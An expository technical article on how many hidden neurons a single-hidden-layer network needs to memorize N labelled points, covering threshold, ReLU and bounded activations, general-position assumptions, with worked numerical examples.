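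For two classes, the bound of 2N/d + 4 hard-tanh neurons is about twice Baum's count because the proof covers both classes. The largest class needs no tents if its output is set to 1 minus the sum of the remaining tents. This restores a count of about N/d with two classes, but saves only a tenth of the tents with ten classes of equal size. Neurons with two thresholds can also reduce the number, because each can mark a strip on its own. Rajput and colleagues mention later work that used such neurons to extend Baum's result to several classes.

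### Several binary outputs

Baum also considered networks with e separate binary outputs, so that each point has a list of e zeros and ones as its label. Building a separate network for each output would take about eN/d neurons. *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* gives a construction with only

⌊4N/d⌋ ⌈e / ⌊log₂(N/d)⌋⌉

neurons. For large N/d this is smaller than eN/d by a factor of about log₂(N/d)/4.

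Counting strips by class leads to the same formula. We divide the outputs into blocks of k = ⌊log₂(N/d)⌋. Within a block, a point's label is one of 2^k patterns of zeros and ones, and we treat each pattern as a class. By the count above, the points form fewer than N/d + 2^k groups, which is at most 2N/d because 2^k ≤ N/d. Each group uses two threshold neurons, so each of the ⌈e/k⌉ blocks uses fewer than 4N/d. Each pair of neurons feeds every output in the block for which its pattern has a 1, which saves neurons because up to k outputs can share one strip.

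With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, a block has six outputs and 64 patterns, and needs at most 400 neurons. Twelve outputs therefore need at most 800 neurons, compared with 1,200 for separate networks. For a single output the formula also gives 400, four times what the basic construction needs, so sharing reduces the total only when there are enough outputs. The projection method uses 9,999 hidden neurons for any number of outputs, which is fewer than Baum's formula gives for 145 or more.

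### Why real labels need something else

A pair of threshold neurons contributes the same amount at every point in its strip. If (0,0) had the label 1 and (1,2) had the label 3, no output weight on their shared strip could fit both. The method therefore needs groups of points with equal labels. With a few distinct label values, one can treat each value as a class and use it as the output weight for that class's strips. But if all N labels differ, each group has only one point, and the strips use two neurons per point, about twice as many as the projection method.

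No arrangement of fewer than N − 1 threshold neurons can fit arbitrary real labels, even when the points are in general position. On N given points, m threshold neurons can produce only finitely many hidden matrices, because every entry is 0 or 1. For each matrix, the network's N outputs depend linearly on m + 1 numbers, the output weights and the constant. If m + 1 is less than N, the outputs from each matrix lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of the space of all label lists, and finitely many such subspaces cannot cover it. A network with about N/d neurons can fit arbitrary real labels only if its neurons give different outputs at different points of the same strip, as ReLU neurons can.

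## Real-valued labels with about 4N/d ReLU neurons

Bubeck and colleagues state in Proposition 4 of their 2020 paper that 4⌈N/d⌉ ReLU neurons can fit any real labels on N points in general position in d dimensions. As in Baum's construction, each strip contains d data points and misses all the others. A strip now takes four neurons instead of two, but its output can vary from point to point, so the d points inside it can have different labels.

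### The derivative neuron

Take two ReLU neurons whose weight vectors differ only by δv, where v is some vector and δ is a small positive number. Subtract one from the other and divide by δ:

[max(0, (u + δv)·x − b) − max(0, u·x − b)] / δ.

Bubeck and colleagues call this pair a derivative neuron because, as δ shrinks, its output approaches the rate at which a ReLU's output changes when its weights move in the direction v. Where u·x is well below b, both ReLUs output zero, so the pair does too. Where u·x is well above b, both are active and their outputs differ by δv·x, so the pair outputs v·x. A derivative neuron is therefore linear on one side of a hyperplane and zero on the other.

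In a thin region close to the hyperplane, only one of the two ReLUs is active, and the output is neither zero nor v·x. No data point may lie in this region. This holds if δ|v·x_i| is smaller than |u·x_i − b| for every data point x_i, so Bubeck and colleagues set δ to half the smallest value of |u·x_i − b| / |v·x_i|.

With this δ, the pair exactly equals its limit at every data point. This is why the limiting function may count as two ReLUs, which one referee asked about in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Network size and size of the weights in memorization* (2020). The equality depends on ReLU being piecewise linear. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, divide the space of hidden weights into regions according to which neurons are active on which data points. Within a region, the network's outputs on the data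 are linear in the hidden weights. A small enough δ keeps both ReLUs of the pair in the same region. With a curved activation such as tanh, the pair would only approach its limit as δ went to zero.

### Fitting d labels in one strip

Suppose the hyperplane u·x = b passes through d data points and no others. As before, choose τ small enough that the strip between u·x = b − τ and u·x = b + τ contains no other data. Take a derivative neuron that switches on at u·x = b − τ, and subtract from it one with the same v that switches on at u·x = b + τ. The difference is v·x inside the strip and zero outside it, because both neurons are zero before the strip and both equal v·x beyond it.

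Choosing v so that v·x_i = y_i at the d points in the strip means solving d linear equations in the d coordinates of v. The method repeats this for each group of d points, though the last group may be smaller. Each strip's function is zero at all data points outside the strip, so the sum of these functions fits every label.

The count is four times Baum's because each edge of a strip takes two neurons instead of one, and because every point with a non-zero label must lie in a strip. Baum needed strips only for the smaller class, which has at most half the points. However, a group here can be any d points, whatever their labels.

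The proof gives a procedure for finding the weights, although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* that this result comes without an algorithm for doing so. Each group requires solving one set of linear equations for the hyperplane and another for the labels. The proof does not show that gradient descent would find such weights.

### A gap in the proof and how to close it

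The equations v·x_i = y_i have a solution for every choice of labels only if the d points are linearly independent as vectors. Bubeck and colleagues say the points are independent "by the general position assumption", but the hyperplane definition of general position that they use does not imply this. If the hyperplane through the d points also passes through the origin, the points span at most d − 1 dimensions and are dependent.

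The running example contains such a case. The line 2x − y = 0 passes through (0,0) and (1,2). Suppose these points have the labels 3 and 5. At (0,0), v·x is zero for every v, so no choice of v gives the label 3. The same problem can also occur without a data point at the origin. If a strip contained (1,2) and (2,4), the output at (2,4) would always be twice the output at (1,2).

Karhadkar and colleagues define general position by linear independence, as Cover did. Assuming linear independence instead would make the label equations solvable but break a different step, so the proof as written needs both conditions. For example, any two of the points (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2) are linearly independent, but all three lie on the line x + y = 2, so a strip around the line through any two also contains the third.

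A better repair is to keep the hyperplane definition and perturb the bias as well as the weights. The derivative neuron becomes

[max(0, (u + δv)·x − b + δq) − max(0, u·x − b)] / δ,

where q is a number. On its active side it outputs v·x + q. The condition on δ is the same as before, with v·x_i + q in place of v·x_i, and the number of neurons does not change.

The label equations are now v·x_i + q = y_i. They are solvable for all labels if the extended vectors (x_i, 1) are linearly independent. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) states this independence as a lemma for any data points that share a hyperplane, under the same definition of general position. If the extended vectors in some group were dependent, we could add other data points until there were d + 1 in all. Their extended vectors would still be dependent,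 so some non-zero vector (w, b) would be perpendicular to all of them. The hyperplane w·x + b = 0 would then contain d + 1 data points, which general position forbids.

This argument needs at least d + 1 data points, and without them the proposition can fail. Ten points on a line in ten-dimensional space satisfy the definition of general position, because no hyperplane can contain more than ten of them. By the proposition, four ReLUs would be enough to fit any labels on these points. Along the line, the output of four ReLUs has at most four corners, but labels that alternate between 0 and 1 require eight. Vardi and colleagues quote the bound for all points in general position, and with the repair it holds for all such points when N is greater than d.

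The gap has no effect for points drawn at random from a continuous distribution, because the hyperplanes avoid the origin with probability one. It can matter for real data, where the unrepaired construction fails if even one all-zero input, such as a completely black image, has a non-zero label.

### The repaired strip on two points

The labels 3 at (0,0) and 5 at (1,2) give two equations for three unknowns, the two coordinates of v and the number q, so there are many solutions. One is the function 2x + 3, with v = (2,0) and q = 3. Take τ = ½ and δ = 0.04. The four ReLUs are

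- A = max(0, 2x − y + 0.5),
- A′ = max(0, 2.08x − y + 0.62),
- B = max(0, 2x − y − 0.5),
- B′ = max(0, 2.08x − y − 0.38).

A and B switch on at the same lines as the threshold neurons A and B in Baum's construction. A′ and B′ are copies of them with 0.04 × (2x + 3) added inside. The output weights are 1/δ = 25 or −25, and the strip is

f = 25(A′ − A) − 25(B′ − B).

| Point | A′ | A | B′ | B | Output |
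|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 × 0.12 = 3 |
| (1,2) | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 × 0.20 = 5 |
| (3,1) | 5.86 | 5.5 | 4.86 | 4.5 | 0 |
| (4,4) | 4.94 | 4.5 | 3.94 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 2.70 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (2,3) | 1.78 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0,3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4,1) | 7.94 | 7.5 | 6.94 | 6.5 | 0 |

At the five points beyond the strip, A′ − A equals B′ − B, so the two differences cancel. At (0,3), on the near side, all four ReLUs are inactive.

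Any δ up to 0.1 works for these points. If δ were 0.2, B′ would be active at (1,2), and the output there would be 2.5 instead of 5. The general formula gives a smaller value, δ = 1/28, and hence output weights of 28. As points get closer to the edges of a strip, δ must shrink and the weights grow. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjecture that networks this small must also be steep.

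### Where the network stores the labels

Threshold neurons can encode label values only in their output weights, and each neuron has just one. A ReLU neuron's output also depends on the exact values of its d hidden weights and its bias, and these d + 1 numbers can encode d labels.

In the example, the labels 3 and 5 affect only the small differences between A and A′ and between B and B′. In each pair, the coefficient of x rises by 0.08 and the constant by 0.12, which are 0.04 times the 2 and the 3 in 2x + 3. For the labels 1 and 7, one could use 6x + 1 instead, with increases of 0.24 and 0.04 and the same output weights, 25 and −25. Multiplying the hidden weights and biases by 25 would make every output weight 1 or −1, since 25 max(0, t) equals max(0, 25t).

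Unlike the projection method, this arrangement requires new hidden weights when the labels change. If each point has e real labels, the outputs can share a strip's A and B, but each output needs its own A′ and B′, so each strip requires 2 + 2e neurons.

### When the construction saves neurons

One ReLU per data point is always enough, so the construction is useful only when 4⌈N/d⌉ is less than N, which never happens in four dimensions or fewer. The eight points in the plane would need four strips and 16 neurons, twice the eight needed with one neuron per point. In five dimensions, the construction saves about a fifth of the neurons when N is large, and the saving grows with d. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, it uses 400 neurons.

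If the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 were in general position, they would form 17 groups, and 68 ReLUs could output any 50,000 real numbers, including the class numbers from 0 to 9 that Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives as labels. Yun and colleagues needed 106 neurons for the same data set, but their network has ten separate outputs, one per class. With ten outputs and unrestricted real labels, each of the 17 strips would need 22 neurons, for a total of 374. The tents of Yun and colleagues therefore need fewer neurons for ordinary classification with one output per class, because points of the same class can share a constant output.

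### Half as many neurons without strips

Madden and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, describe a more general form of the idea behind the derivative neuron. For a network with m hidden neurons, the Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each of the N outputs changes with each hidden weight. If it has rank N, then for any list of labels, some change to the hidden weights moves the outputs in the direction of those labels. A network with 2m neurons can isolate this change in the outputs by including a slightly altered copy of each neuron, subtracting the original, and dividing by the size of the alteration.

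In these terms, the strips start with two neurons for every d points. Karhadkar and colleagues give a reason to expect that fewer would be enough. They show that, for generic data, most conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons give a Jacobian of rank N once m is at least N/d and at least some multiple of a logarithmic term. However, when N is greater than d, hyperplanes can produce only some of the conceivable patterns.

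A construction with parallel hyperplanes works. Choose a direction in which all the points have different projections, sort the points by projection, and divide the list into groups of d + 1. Place a threshold just before each group and give it one derivative neuron, including the bias term q, that is active on that group and all later ones. The first neuron can fit all the labels in its group because general position makes the d + 1 extended vectors linearly independent. Each later neuron fits the difference between its group's labels and the total output of the earlier neurons, and it doesn't change the fit on earlier groups because it is inactive there.

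This takes two ReLUs for every d + 1 points, or 2⌈N/(d + 1)⌉ in total, about half of 4⌈N/d⌉. It saves neurons even in two dimensions if N is large enough. The construction needs the points to be in general position only to solve for the labels, because the hyperplanes do not have to pass through any data points.

The eight points in the plane then need six neurons. Sorted by 5x + y, they form the groups (0,0), (0,3), (1,0), then (1,2), (2,3), (3,1), and finally (4,1), (4,4). To give (0,0) the label 3, (1,2) the label 5 and the other points 0, as the strip did, the network can output

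- 3 − 3x − y where 5x + y is less than 6,
- (35 − 10x − 5y)/3 where it is between 6 and 18,
- 0 where it is greater than 18,

apart from thin transitions at the thresholds. At (1,2), for example, the output is (35 − 10 − 10)/3 = 5. Six neurons would be enough for any other real labels on these points as well.

For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, this version uses 34 neurons in 17 groups. All the neurons share the vector u and the number δ, and each group has its own vector v, number q and threshold. The network therefore has about 55,000 adjustable numbers to fit 50,000 labels.

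## When data are in general position, and what to do when they are not

The constructions that use about N/d neurons all assume general position. Randomly drawn points satisfy this condition, but many real data sets do not, and large ones are impractical to check completely.

### Three versions of the condition

The usual definition of general position allows at most d points on any hyperplane. Huang and Huang limit the number of points on flats of every dimension, meaning lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents, whether or not they pass through the origin. No three points may lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on, up to no d + 1 on a hyperplane.

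The two versions agree when there are more than d points. For example, if three of 11 points in ten-dimensional space lie on a line, the other eight add at most eight dimensions to the line, so all 11 lie on a hyperplane, which the usual version also forbids. With ten points or fewer, the usual version rules out nothing, so it allows the ten points on a line for which the ReLU count failed, but Huang and Huang's version excludes them.

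The third version, Cover's, requires every set of d points to be linearly independent. Rajput and colleagues give this version in a footnote and the hyperplane version in a table caption, but the two are not equivalent. Shifting all the points by the same vector can change whether they are linearly independent, but not which of them share a hyperplane.

If the hyperplane version holds and N is greater than d, each choice of d points determines one hyperplane, and the points are linearly independent as long as that hyperplane misses the origin. There are finitely many such hyperplanes, so almost any shift of the data makes both versions true. The biases can absorb the shift, so it requires no extra neurons. The extra number q in the repaired ReLU construction has the same effect.

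### Random points and small shifts

A set of d + 1 points x_i in d dimensions lies on a common hyperplane exactly when the square matrix with rows (1, x_i) has determinant zero, as Cardinal and Sharir (2022) explain in *Improved Algebraic Degeneracy Testing*. For (0,0), (1,2) and (2,4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so the points lie on a line. For (0,0), (1,2) and (2,3), it is −1, so they do not.

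Points drawn independently from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, are in general position with probability one. Any d of them almost surely lie on exactly one hyperplane, which has zero volume, so another point lands on it with probability zero. Since there are finitely many ways to choose d + 1 points, the probability that some d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane is also zero.

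By a similar argument, arbitrarily small changes to the points can make all the determinants non-zero, because each determinant is a polynomial in the coordinates and is not zero everywhere.

Such a shift does not help fit the original data. In Baum's construction, a point at (2,4) with label 0 fell inside the strip around (0,0) and (1,2). If that point is moved to (2,3.99), a thinner strip can exclude it, but that strip still contains (2,4), so the network mislabels the original point.

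### How real data break the condition

Data are not in general position if more than d points have the same value in some coordinate, because those points all lie on one hyperplane. With binary inputs, each coordinate has only two possible values, so any set of more than 2d points breaks the condition. With 256 possible values per pixel, any set of more than 256d images does. *On subsets of lattice cubes avoiding affine and spherical degeneracies* (2025) studies how many grid points can be chosen without such coincidences.

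Categorical inputs often violate general position. A common encoding gives each category its own coordinate, which is 1 for members of that category and 0 for all others. These coordinates always sum to 1, so the whole data set lies on a hyperplane.

A pixel that never changes also confines the data to a lower-dimensional flat. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs each. Some pixels near the corners are blank in every image, so the images lie in a flat of dimension r, smaller than 784.

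If the points lie in a flat of dimension r and are in general position within it, r replaces d in the neuron counts, as with the points in a plane considered earlier. This holds because every hyperplane that crosses the flat without containing it meets it in a flat of dimension r − 1.

For MNIST, ⌈N/d⌉ would be 77 with all 784 dimensions. If 84 pixels were always blank and nothing else reduced the dimension, r would be 700 and the count would rise to 86. Always-blank pixels break the general-position assumption completely, but they add only about one neuron for every ten pixels.

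Removing those pixels does not guarantee general position. If a pixel has ink in only one image, the other 59,999 still lie on a hyperplane. But the strips can be built under a weaker condition. A suitable hyperplane exists whenever the flat through a group contains no point of the other class, because almost every hyperplane containing that flat then misses every point of the other class.

### The cost of checking

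The simplest check for general position computes one determinant for every choice of d + 1 points. That means 56 determinants for eight points in the plane, but about 10²⁴⁴ for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. In discussing the linear-independence version of the problem, *Full Spark Frames* (2011) points out that a problem is not necessarily hard just because the obvious method is slow.

For a fixed dimension, faster methods take time proportional to N^d. *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips, 2026) cites a matching lower bound by Erickson and Seidel for algorithms that only test which side of a hyperplane a point is on. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm of any kind can reduce the exponent below d. In November 2026, *On a unit ball placement problem* still gave N^d as the running time of the known algorithms.

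Checking for general position is harder when the dimension can grow with the data. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) shows that checking the linear-independence version is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time method exists only if P = NP. The same holds for the hyperplane version, because one can rescale non-zero vectors to end on a single hyperplane that does not pass through the origin, without changing any linear dependence. Within that hyperplane, a set of vectors that fails the linear-independence version becomes a set of points that fails the hyperplane version.

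Another option is to discard points until the rest are in general position, but *Finding Points in General Position* (2015) proves that finding the largest such subset is NP-hard.

Baum's construction does not need the full check. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, it uses at most 50 hyperplanes, so testing every point against each of them takes at most 500,000 inner products. If a hyperplane passes through a point of the other class, one can try grouping the points differently.

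### Slicing sets that are not in general position

Huang and Huang replace general position with the requirement that the points can be divided into slices of d points each, though the last may have fewer. The points in each slice must be in general position and lie on a hyperplane with all earlier slices on one side and all later slices on the other.

One neuron per slice can then fit any binary labels, because slightly rotating a slice's hyperplane can again split its points in any chosen way. Neuron i outputs 1 on all later slices, 0 on all earlier ones, and either value on points in its own slice, depending on the rotation. A point in slice i therefore activates the first i − 1 or the first i neurons. With output weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the network outputs 1 if the number of active neurons is odd and 0 if it is even. The rotation of each slice's hyperplane can therefore be chosen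 so that the network outputs the correct label for every point in the slice.

A last slice with only one point needs no neuron, so the count is ⌊(N − 2)/d + 1⌋. Huang and Huang show that three neurons are enough for the eight corners of a cube, which are not in general position. They also give eight points in general position in the plane that do not meet their condition, so the condition is not simply weaker than general position.

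Huang and Huang's largest example is the four-dimensional cube, whose 16 corners are the points with every coordinate equal to 0 or 1. They state that four threshold neurons can realise any binary labelling of these corners, whereas the N − 1 bound gives 15. The hyperplanes where the coordinates sum to 1, 2 and 3 contain four, six and four corners respectively. Six corners are too many for one slice, so they split the middle group according to the first coordinate.

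| Corners | How many | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| One 1 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Two 1s, including the first coordinate | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Two 1s, not including the first coordinate | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Three 1s | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 1111 | 1 | 4 |

The rotations determine which of the two numbers in each middle row applies. However, 0000 and 1111 both activate an even number of neurons, so the parity rule gives them the same label. Huang and Huang do not explain what to do when 0000 and 1111 should have different labels.

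Four neurons are still enough in that case if the output only has to be positive on one class and negative on the other, which is how Huang and Huang define a classifier. Let class A be the class that contains 0000. The six corners with two 1s form an octahedron. However they are labelled, we can choose two planes, and a side of each, so that the class A corners among them are either those on the chosen side of both planes or those on the chosen side of at least one.

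Let n_2 and n_3 be the neurons for these two planes, tilted so that both output 0 on corners with fewer than two 1s and 1 on corners with more than two. Let n_1 output 0 on 0000 and on the class A corners with one 1, and 1 everywhere else. Let n_4 output 1 on 1111 and on the corners with three 1s that are not in class A, and 0 everywhere else. The output is then

- 0.5 − n_1 + n_2 + n_3 − 2n_4 if one plane is enough,
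- 0.5 − 2n_1 + n_2 + n_3 − n_4 if class A requires both.

Each is positive on class A and negative on the other class, so the claim of four neurons holds.

Huang and Huang also give a more flexible method that repeatedly takes slices from the outside of the remaining points. Each slice except the last needs a second neuron to separate it from the rest, for a total of 2⌊(N − 2)/d + 1⌋ − 1 neurons. This works for every set in general position, but for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions it takes 199 neurons, about twice Baum's count.

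If an outer face contains too many points, we can treat them as a data set in a lower-dimensional flat and slice them again. In the worst case, the slicing continues until the remaining points lie on lines, and the bound rises to N − 1.

### When points nearly share a hyperplane

General position is an all-or-nothing condition. A point that misses a hyperplane by a billionth satisfies it as fully as a distant point does, but the strip around the hyperplane must be extremely thin to exclude it.

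The ReLU strip that gave (0,0) and (1,2) the labels 3 and 5 had edges at 2x − y = −½ and ½, and output weights of 10 were large enough. If a point with label 0 is added at (2,3.99), where 2x − y = 0.01, the strip's upper edge must lie below 0.01. At (1,2), the second ReLU of the pair at that edge has 5δ added to its input and must stay inactive, so 5δ must also be less than 0.01. The output weights are 1/δ, so they must exceed 500. A threshold neuron has no slope to steepen, but its threshold must be equally precise.

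Random data contain many near-violations of general position. Bubeck and colleagues consider N random points on the unit sphere and a hyperplane through d of them. The other points mostly lie within about 1/√d of the hyperplane, so the closest is likely to be only about 1/(N√d) away. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this distance is about 10⁻⁵, and the construction's weights grow in inverse proportion to it.

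### Requiring a minimum distance instead

Much of the later work on deeper networks assumes that the points are at least some distance δ apart. This assumption neither implies general position nor follows from it, because points that far apart may all lie on one line, and points in general position may be arbitrarily close together.

In *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations*, Vershynin (2020) explains why threshold networks cannot save neurons if the data points are only assumed to be distinct. A first layer of m threshold neurons divides a line into at most m + 1 intervals. All points in one interval produce the same first-layer outputs, so the network gives them the same final output. N points on a line can therefore require N − 1 neurons in the first layer, however deep the network is. A minimum distance δ between points limits this problem, because a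 segment of length 2 then has room for at most 1 + 2/δ of them.

Vershynin assumes the data points are unit vectors separated by a minimum distance that depends weakly on the layer widths. Random threshold neurons in the first layers, each active on only a small share of inputs, turn the data into nearly perpendicular vectors. Each neuron in a later layer then fits a separate batch of points. The theorem applies only to networks with at least three hidden layers.

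Rajput and colleagues restate the size of Vershynin's construction in terms of δ, as about e^(1/δ²) + √N neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is about 55 when δ is 0.5 but exceeds 10⁴³ when δ is 0.1.

Rajput and colleagues reduced that term to about 1/δ. Their first layer uses random hyperplanes to give every point a different list of zeros and ones. If the angle between two points is at least δ, a random hyperplane through the origin separates them with probability at least δ/2π. All m hyperplanes therefore fail to separate some pair with probability at most

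N(N − 1)/2 × (1 − δ/2π)^m.

For 10,000 points and δ = 0.1, this falls below 1 at about 1,100 hyperplanes, whatever the dimension. Several more layers compress the lists and fit the labels, and the number of these layers grows slowly as δ shrinks.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, use a relative measure, Δ, which bounds the ratio of the largest distance between points to the smallest. The number of parameters in their networks grows like N^(2/3) plus the logarithm of Δ. In colour images with 256 values per channel, the coarse pixel values make general position fail, but they also keep distinct images at least one unit apart, so the ratio cannot be very large. For ImageNet, the base-2 logarithm of Δ is below 17.

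These savings require the number of layers to grow with N. Park and colleagues cite a result by Bartlett and others that ReLU networks of fixed depth need on the order of N/log N parameters to memorise even one favourable set of N points. So even when the points are well separated, a single-hidden-layer network cannot memorise them with far fewer than N/d neurons.

For nearly perpendicular unit vectors, Bubeck and colleagues fit most labels approximately using a single hidden layer of N/d ReLU neurons, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the allowed error. Their network has much smaller weights than the one made of strips.

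### Bounds that depend on the classes

The assumptions above don't depend on the labels, because they have to work for every labelling. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, instead ask how large a network a particular labelled data set needs. They cover each class with balls centred on some of its points. The closer a ball's centre is to the other class, the smaller the ball must be.

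Their network has two hidden layers of threshold neurons. The first consists of random hyperplanes, enough to separate every pair of points with different labels. Each neuron in the second layer recognises the points of one class near a chosen point, and is inactive on the whole of the other class. If M₋ and M₊ balls cover the two classes, the data lie within distance R of the origin, and the centres of opposite classes are at least δ apart, the number of neurons is at most on the order of

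M₋ + (R/δ) log(2M₋M₊) + Rω.

Here ω measures how spread out the points within a ball are, relative to the distance to the other class. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, ω is at most on the order of k/δ. None of these terms has to grow with N. For example, two well-separated clusters can each fit in one ball, and adding points inside those balls does not increase the bound.

When labels alternate along a line, each ball can contain only one point, and the bound rises to slightly more than one neuron per point. The bound therefore does not improve on the worst-case counts, but it can be much smaller for an easy classification problem. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, by Dirksen and colleagues, extends the method to image networks whose output does not change when an image is shifted. One component of the covering can then include all the shifted copies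 of an image.

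## Bounded non-linear activations: N neurons are enough

The proofs that one neuron per point is enough for threshold and ReLU networks rely on neurons that are constant on one side of a hyperplane. These neurons put zeros in the hidden matrix (after subtracting a constant if necessary) and make it triangular. The logistic function and tanh are not constant on any interval, so their hidden matrices don't have these zeros.

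Huang and Babri proved in 1998 that a single-hidden-layer network with at most N neurons can fit any real labels on any N distinct points with zero error. Their theorem covers every activation that is bounded and non-linear and has a limit at plus infinity or at minus infinity.

For a bounded function, "non-linear" means "not constant", because a sloping straight line is unbounded. The theorem requires the activation to have a limit at only one infinity, and the activation need not be continuous or increasing. The theorem covers the logistic function, tanh, the threshold, the bell curve e^(−t²), and a function that equals sin t for negative t and 0 otherwise. It does not cover ReLU, which is unbounded, or the ordinary sine, which has no limit in either direction.

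### Why the threshold result does not settle it

If we replace the neurons of a threshold network with very steep logistic ones, the outputs come close to the labels without matching them.

This is easy to fix for sigmoids. If the thresholds fall strictly between data points, the hidden matrix with its added column of ones approaches the threshold network's invertible matrix as the neurons get steeper. The determinant depends continuously on the entries, so it is non-zero once the neurons are steep enough. Solving again for the output weights gives an exact fit.

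This argument works only for activations with different limits at −∞ and +∞, which resemble a step when made steep. A steep bell curve is close to zero everywhere except at a narrow spike, and a function that oscillates forever on one side doesn't resemble a step however steep it is.

Random hidden weights are not a general solution either, although Sartori and Antsaklis claimed they would work with almost any non-linearity. Huang and Babri objected that choosing the weights arbitrarily "is not feasible for any SLFN" (single-hidden-layer network). They presumably meant that it fails for some of these networks, not all, since it works for logistic neurons.

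Randomly drawn weights can fail with the hard-tanh activation, which is linear between −1 and 1 and constant elsewhere. If the data are four points on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each neuron's weight and bias are drawn between −½ and ½, no neuron's input exceeds 0.65 in absolute value. The whole network is then linear on these points, so it can fit only labels that lie on a straight line, however many neurons it has. Four neurons with well-chosen weights can fit any labels on the same points. This works if neuron j applies hard-tanh to 10(s − s_j), where s is the position on the line, so that it outputs 0 at its own point s_j and 1 at every later point.

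### A near-triangular hidden matrix

Huang and Babri's proof is constructive, meaning it gives a way to find the weights. The proof below is a reconstruction from the theorem's assumptions and may differ from theirs.

Suppose the activation φ tends to L at plus infinity. (If the limit is at minus infinity, reverse the signs of the hidden weights and biases.) Project the points onto a line and sort them, as in the projection method, so that s_1 < s_2 < … < s_N. Pick a number t_0 where φ(t_0) differs from L, and let neuron j compute

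φ(t_0 + k(s − s_j)),

where s is the projection of the input and k is a positive number. At its own point, neuron j outputs φ(t_0) whatever k is. At later points its input grows with k, so its output approaches L. At earlier points its input goes to minus infinity, and the output can take any value that φ takes.

After we subtract L from every entry of the hidden matrix, the entries below the diagonal shrink to zero as k grows, and each diagonal entry is φ(t_0) − L. The entries above the diagonal are unknown but bounded.

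The determinant is a signed sum of products, each with one entry from every row and every column. The product along the diagonal is (φ(t_0) − L)^N, which is not zero. Every other product contains at least one entry from below the diagonal. As k grows, that entry tends to zero while the other factors stay bounded, so the product tends to zero. For large enough k, the determinant is therefore non-zero, and the equations have a solution for any labels.

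Subtracting L from each neuron's output changes the network only by a constant, which adjusting c can cancel. With c, the column of ones can also replace the last neuron's column, so N − 1 neurons are enough. Without c, an extra neuron supplies the constant, for a total of N.

The proof uses each assumption once. Because φ is not constant, t_0 exists. The one-sided limit makes the entries below the diagonal tend to zero, and boundedness prevents the entries above it from growing fast enough to offset this.

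A different argument does without boundedness. Suppose that the columns such neurons can produce on the N points do not fill N-dimensional space. Then there are fixed numbers r_1, …, r_N, not all zero, such that every neuron's outputs, multiplied by these numbers, add up to zero. Let r_i be the first that is not zero, and take a neuron with slope k whose input at s_i is t. As k grows, its outputs at all later points tend to L, and the equation becomes

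r_i φ(t) + L(r_(i+1) + … + r_N) = 0.

This would make φ constant, which it is not. The columns therefore span the space, and some N of them form an invertible matrix. The argument works for any non-constant activation with a finite limit at plus or minus infinity, including ReLU, which tends to 0 at minus infinity.

### Three points and logistic neurons

The logistic function tends to 0 at minus infinity, so using that limit avoids the subtraction. Take t_0 = 0, where the logistic function equals ½, and k = 5. For points with projections 0, 1 and 2, neuron j outputs φ(5(s_j − s)), and the rows of the hidden matrix are

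- (0.5, 0.9933, 0.99995) for the point at 0,
- (0.0067, 0.5, 0.9933) for the point at 1,
- (0.00005, 0.0067, 0.5) for the point at 2.

Let the labels be 5, −1 and 2. If the small entries were exactly 0 and the large ones exactly 1, the output weights would be 22, −10 and 4. With the real neurons, those weights give 5.07, −0.88 and 1.93. Solving with the actual matrix gives weights of about 22.63, −10.53 and 4.14, which fit all three labels exactly, apart from rounding. The actual matrix has determinant 0.118, close to the 0.125 of the triangular matrix.

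### Any activation except a polynomial

The result also holds for many activations that have no limit. Allan Pinkus's survey, *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999), contains a theorem that N neurons can fit any N distinct points if the activation is continuous and not a polynomial. Tasdighi Kalat's 2019 slides, which have the same title, list this theorem alongside two earlier results, Ito's from 1996 for continuous, non-decreasing sigmoids and Huang and Babri's theorem.

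Bubeck and colleagues give a short proof by counting dimensions. For a given activation, the lists of outputs that networks of any size can produce on the N data points form a linear subspace of N-dimensional space. Large enough networks with a non-polynomial activation can approximate any continuous function, so this subspace comes arbitrarily close to every list of labels. A linear subspace can only do that if it is the whole space. The output lists of single neurons span it, so some N of these lists form a basis, and a network of the corresponding N neurons can fit any labels.

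The proof shows that suitable hidden weights exist but does not construct them. Bubeck and colleagues credit the N-neuron result to a 2017 paper by Bach, and a version with N + 1 neurons to Bengio and others in 2006, but the theorem in Pinkus's survey is older than both.

Bubeck and colleagues state their proposition for any activation that is not a polynomial, but it also needs some regularity condition, such as continuity. Some discontinuous functions g satisfy g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t) for all s and t. They are not polynomials, but given three equally spaced points on a line, a neuron with activation g always outputs at the middle point the average of its outputs at the other two. A network of such neurons has the same property, so it cannot fit the labels 0, 1 and 0 at those points, however many neurons it has.

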